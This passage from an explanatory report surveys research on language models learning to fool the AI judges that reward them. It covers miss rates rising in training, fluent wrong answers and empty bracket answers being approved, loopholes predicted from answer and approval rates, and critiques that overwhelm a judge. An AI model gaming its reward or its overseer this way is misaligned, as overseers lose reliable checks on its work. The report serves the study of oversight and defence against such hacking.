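*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect in small models. Wang trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. A judge was asked whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the more strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", the higher the reward. To measure misses, Wang counted a solution as passed if the judge's score was at least as high as a threshold that 80% of right answers had met before training.

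| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |

An operator who relied on the middle column would have badly overestimated every judge. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points on average, even as the judges approved more answers. Many of the wrong answers they approved were fluent solutions with one mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

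Wang also asked whether the judge's lead over the trained model determines how soon the model fools it. In one planned comparison, a judge with a larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. The judge's own quality may matter more than its lead, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two effects. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the results provide little evidence about clearly weaker overseers.

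High accuracy on ordinary answers does not protect a judge from being exploited. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a judge that was 97.9% accurate on such answers but approved a lone bracket as the solution to 63% of problems. Training on hard problems exploited flaws in this judge in all three runs, compared with one run in three for a less accurate judge. Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model to produce such empty answers occasionally, because otherwise they were too rare for training to reinforce. Training exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs, and each time the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced answers of that kind and how often the judge approved them. In four further runs, a rule blocked one flaw, and the product predicted the first exploited flaw in three of them. A developer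 can measure both rates before training starts.

Training against an imperfect judge doesn't always do harm. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the true score rose to 0.87 when the judge was a language model. With one flawed checker, the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, while the score from the checker was 0.94.

A critic can also slow the decline. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward for each solution was the average of eight separate verdicts, yet the verdicts matched the truth less and less as training went on. When the trained model also wrote critiques of its own solutions for the judge to read, the judge's performance held steady for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with critiques and 72.6% without, compared with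 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

Kenton and colleagues then replaced the judge with an even weaker one. The trained model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. This suggests extra compute can substitute for some of a judge's capability if it brings in new arguments. But without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until they persuaded the judge to reject almost every solution, right or wrong.

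### Resetting the budget after an upgrade

An operator can test whether a larger budget will be enough by running the overseer on the new model's outputs at two budgets. Suppose 4,000 tokens gave a d′ of 2.0 on the old model's outputs but give only 1.4 on the new model's. If drift has fallen but is the same for every case, d′ grows with the square root of the budget, and about 8,200 tokens would restore it to 2.0.

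To test that assumption, the operator runs the same cases at 16,000 tokens, where d′ should be 2.8 if drift is constant. If the measured d′ is only 1.6, the variable-drift formula gives a ceiling of about 1.7, so no budget would restore the old performance. The operator would then need to add a critic or a tool, or use a stronger overseer.

If training used the overseer's verdicts as a reward, the test cases should come from the fully trained model. The operator should also keep a separate check that isn't used in training. If the overseer passes more outputs over time while that check shows no improvement, the model is probably learning to pass the overseer's review rather than to do better work.
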